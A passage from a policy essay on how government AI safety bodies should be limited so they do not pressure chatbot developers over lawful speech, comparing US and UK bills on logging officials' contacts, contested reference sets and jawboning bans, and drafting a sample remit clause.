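British ministers come closest to using both legality and severity to draw the line. Elected legislators have already decided which content is unlawful, so officials need not make new judgments about speech, and the severity test keeps them from pursuing trivial offences. But the two tests together exclude lawful persuasion, even on a very large scale. A company that quietly tuned a popular chatbot to favour one party might change more votes than any fraudster, probably without breaking any criminal law. AISI already works outside this line, which suggests that its staff, or the ministers who fund them,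 don't find it adequate.

Drawing the line by both actor and capability would let the body measure what a hostile state could do with any model, including an American or British one. That would fix an oddity in CAISI's present task. But laboratory testers cannot tell who will use a model. One that can keep a thousand personas in character for a hostile state can do so for a political consultant too, with the same test result. The actor test matters only when officials look at real posts, where it is hardest to apply.

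Adding severity to any of these pairs would help managers decide what to fund, but it would do little to protect speech, because of the problem with case D.

### Published contacts with developers

Several groups want officials to disclose what they say to companies. FIRE's proposed Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act, described in FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, would make federal officials report their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. The Cruz–Wyden bill, which AEI's *The JAWBONE Act* identifies as Senate Bill 4749, has the more detailed scheme:

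1. NIST writes standards for logging messages from federal officials to AI providers, online services and broadcasters about what these companies publish. This includes messages about the companies' general policies.
2. Agencies send the logged messages to a central portal at least every 120 days.
3. The White House science office publishes a description of each message and identifies every request in it for a change of content, "whether implied or express".
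4. Some congressional leaders can see the full record, and the public version may leave out whatever freedom-of-information law protects.

A CAISI letter that included a model's score on political questions would probably have to go into the log, even if it contained no threat. However, the bill exempts classified messages, and CAISI does some of its work for the national security agencies. NIST would also write the rules for logging letters from CAISI, its own safety body.

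The log would have exposed CISA's switchboarding, but slowly. An agency reporting every 120 days could have waited until 12 February 2021, more than three months after the election, to disclose a message sent on 15 October 2020. People whose posts were removed would still have learned which official had flagged them and when, which is much of what the *Murthy* plaintiffs couldn't prove. The log might also have discouraged some requests, because an official who knows that a message will become public has a reason to ask whether sending it is part of the job.

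The Cato Institute would go further and let the public read the messages themselves, with redactions, because a summary depends on the person who writes it. It also wants a clear penalty for officials who don't report. The penalty matters most for conversations, which the bill covers but which it relies partly on employees to report themselves.

Without a public log of an agency's messages to companies, outsiders have to know what to ask for. *Did Biden Admin Use AI to Censor Speech?* (Allen, 2025) reported that Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group, had filed a freedom-of-information request for NIST documents that mention misinformation and similar ideas. A log would have shown any such messages to companies without a request, but not NIST's internal plans.

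Disclosure rules do not address threats that officials make in public. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answer a misrepresentation to consumers. According to FIRE, he had earlier represented Missouri in *Murthy*, arguing that federal pressure on platforms was unconstitutional. Neither the SMART Act nor the Cruz–Wyden log would have covered him because he was a state official. FIRE suggests that states adopt similar laws.

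### Public reference sets and contested claims

If a body publishes its reference set, outsiders can dispute individual entries, as they can with the AISI team's list but not with the benchmarks CAISI kept private.

The usual objection to publishing test questions is that developers will train their models on them, and the models will score well without becoming more accurate. The body could publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next round, which would cost money but wouldn't require keeping old questions secret. Tests that involve pathogens need different treatment, but they don't require a list of disputed claims.

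Publication doesn't stop a body from including contested claims, so a rule has to exclude them. The Cruz–Wyden bill has no such rule, and the idea comes mainly from researchers' trouble with reference sets. In the earlier example of two models, removing the contested claims puts the more accurate model ahead again. The rule would also have kept the origin of COVID-19 off a government list. The Senate Commerce Committee notes that people once dismissed the lab-leak theory as fake news, and that the CIA now considers it the more likely explanation, though with low confidence.

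The weak point is who decides that a claim is contested. If one official's doubt is enough, a government can strike out anything inconvenient. After the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its page on vaccines and autism, an American AI safety body could have called the question open and stopped testing models on it. If the decision requires a consensus of experts, Pielke's questions about who counts as an expert apply again. A panel with members from different political camps might work if any one member could strike out an item. The list would then be short and uncontroversial, which may be appropriate for a government list.

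### Independent review

According to the Cato Institute, the federal government acts against AI companies without setting criteria in advance, publishing its reasons or offering a way to appeal. Cato was writing about sanctions, but these safeguards would also help a developer that thinks a safety body has scored its model unfairly.

Under the Cruz–Wyden bill, inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies, would audit the agencies' message logs at least every two years and check for omissions. A company could also complain that an official had coerced it, and the complaint would go to the inspector general and congressional leaders within 15 days. The bill would protect companies from retaliation, though a company that depends on export licences may not trust that protection.

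According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the homeland security department's inspector general audited CISA's work on misinformation without asking whether the agency had legal authority for it. The committee also says that CISA delayed its answers to the inspector general, and that the department withdrew policies it had told him were in place. This is a partisan account, but whatever the committee's politics, an auditor who checks only whether a programme is well run won't notice that it has exceeded its remit. The audits in the new bill would have a similar weakness, since they test compliance with the logging rules.

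### Statutory bans on requests about lawful speech

The proposed bans differ in how much pressure counts as a violation. The White House framework mentions only coercion for partisan or ideological reasons, so it might not cover coercion by an official who sincerely thought an answer was dangerous to health.

The JAWBONE Act defines coercion as taking a harmful or unfavourable action, threatening one, or implying that one is possible. It gives judges eight factors to consider, which extend the courts' four. Several of the new factors would protect a plain test report, including whether the message carried a disclaimer that it had no legal force and whether it contained a factual statement that could be useful to the company. Another is whether the message led the company to act against its own policies. Officials could not avoid liability by showing that they believed the speech was unprotected.

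Rep. Harriet Hageman's bill is the strictest, because it covers even encouragement. Her office says it would apply to training data and model weights as well as outputs, and to the collection of users' prompts to monitor lawful expression. LegiScan's *US HB9279* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the House Judiciary Committee on the day she introduced it. Both it and the Cruz–Wyden bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless members pass them first.

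In the precedents, these differences matter a good deal.

- The JAWBONE Act's ban would probably not have stopped CISA's switchboarding, because the records show no threat. A ban on encouragement like Hageman's might have, if a court thought the posts expressed a viewpoint, but hers applies only to AI providers.
- The Biden White House's complaints to Facebook are the kind of case the JAWBONE Act aims at. Plaintiffs would not have to show that the pressure had worked, as the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out. They would still need an injury of their own to have standing, and a failed attempt may not injure anyone except the company.
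- Trump's "woke AI" order would mostly survive. The JAWBONE Act exempts directions about an agency's own official use of an AI system, and that is what the procurement rules are.
- The FTC could argue that its theory about ideological bias falls under the exemption for enforcing federal law, as long as it doesn't violate the First Amendment.
- CAISI's scores for DeepSeek would be untouched, because the act protects providers within the United States.
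- Bailey's letter would fall outside both bills. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier argued that a power to enforce consumer law doesn't let an attorney general threaten a company into changing how its product ranks the president. Courts could reach him under the First Amendment, but only if OpenAI or someone else sued.

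Neither bill would bind AISI, or the British unit that flagged posts.

The Cato Institute warns that too strict a ban on government pressure could discourage officials from giving companies useful information in an emergency, while too many exceptions would let a government relabel its pressure to fit them. The R Street Institute worries about a clause in the Cruz–Wyden bill that lets state attorneys general sue on behalf of all their residents, since elected officials could use it against the other party's appointees. It also thinks Hageman's bill would be better with a public log, which could bring improper pressure to light without a lawsuit.

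### A sample remit clause

A clause that combines capability with function, and adds a narrow permission for plain facts, might read:

> The body may measure how well AI systems can deceive, manipulate or persuade people, whoever uses them and whatever the subject, and must publish its methods and results. It may mark an answer false only if a law or an official timetable settled the matter on the day of the test. It may not ask or encourage a developer to remove or change lawful content, except to correct an answer it has marked false or to withhold practical help with serious crime. It must publish every such request.

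| Phrase | Lets in | Keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| "how well AI systems can deceive, manipulate or persuade" | The personas in B, the voice cloning in C, the tuned chatbot in E | Collecting and judging people's posts |
| "whoever uses them" | Companies and domestic campaigns as well as foreign services | A remit that covers only rival countries' models |
| "whatever the subject" | Immigration, vaccines, tax | Nothing by itself |
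| "a law or an official timetable" | The deadline in A | The health advice in D, and nearly all science |
| "on the day of the test" | Rules that have recently changed | Marking a model down later for an answer that was right when it gave it |
| "ask or encourage" | Publishing a finding | A polite email about D or F |
| "practical help with serious crime" | The bank messages in G, hacking, weapons, embezzlement | Content that officials merely call harmful |

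The wording in the second sentence replaces a more natural phrase, "a public record", which would have brought case D back into scope because official health advice is a public record too. Under the narrower wording, the body couldn't mark a chatbot wrong for saying that vaccines cause autism, although the evidence against that claim is extremely strong. Universities and charities would have to check such claims instead. People who trust officials more than the JAWBONE Act's sponsors do will think this a poor trade-off.

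"Serious crime" needs a definition, for instance any offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison. In Britain that would include fraud and foreign interference but not the false communications offence, which has a maximum of less than one year. However carefully it is drafted, though, a legality test can't be safer than the laws it relies on. In Turkey, insulting the president can bring up to four years in prison, so the same clause would let officials ask for chatbots that never insult the president.

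Obernolte and Trahan's draft U.S. House bill shows how loose wording could unintentionally let a safety body judge content. The bill would give CAISI duties on detecting, tracing and labelling synthetic content, which would help in case C without any judgment about truth. It would also have CAISI document tools that assess the "reliability, accuracy, and robustness" of AI systems. The drafters probably meant "accuracy" as a technical term, as an engineer would read it. But the bill doesn't specify what the systems should be accurate about or by whose standard, so a later director could rely on this duty to collect tests that grade answers about vaccines or elections.

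The sample clause also has a gap, because it binds only the body. It would not cover a minister who read a published score and telephoned the developer. In the United States, the Cruz–Wyden bill would at least require a record of such a call. A British government that adopted the clause would need a similar rule for its ministers.
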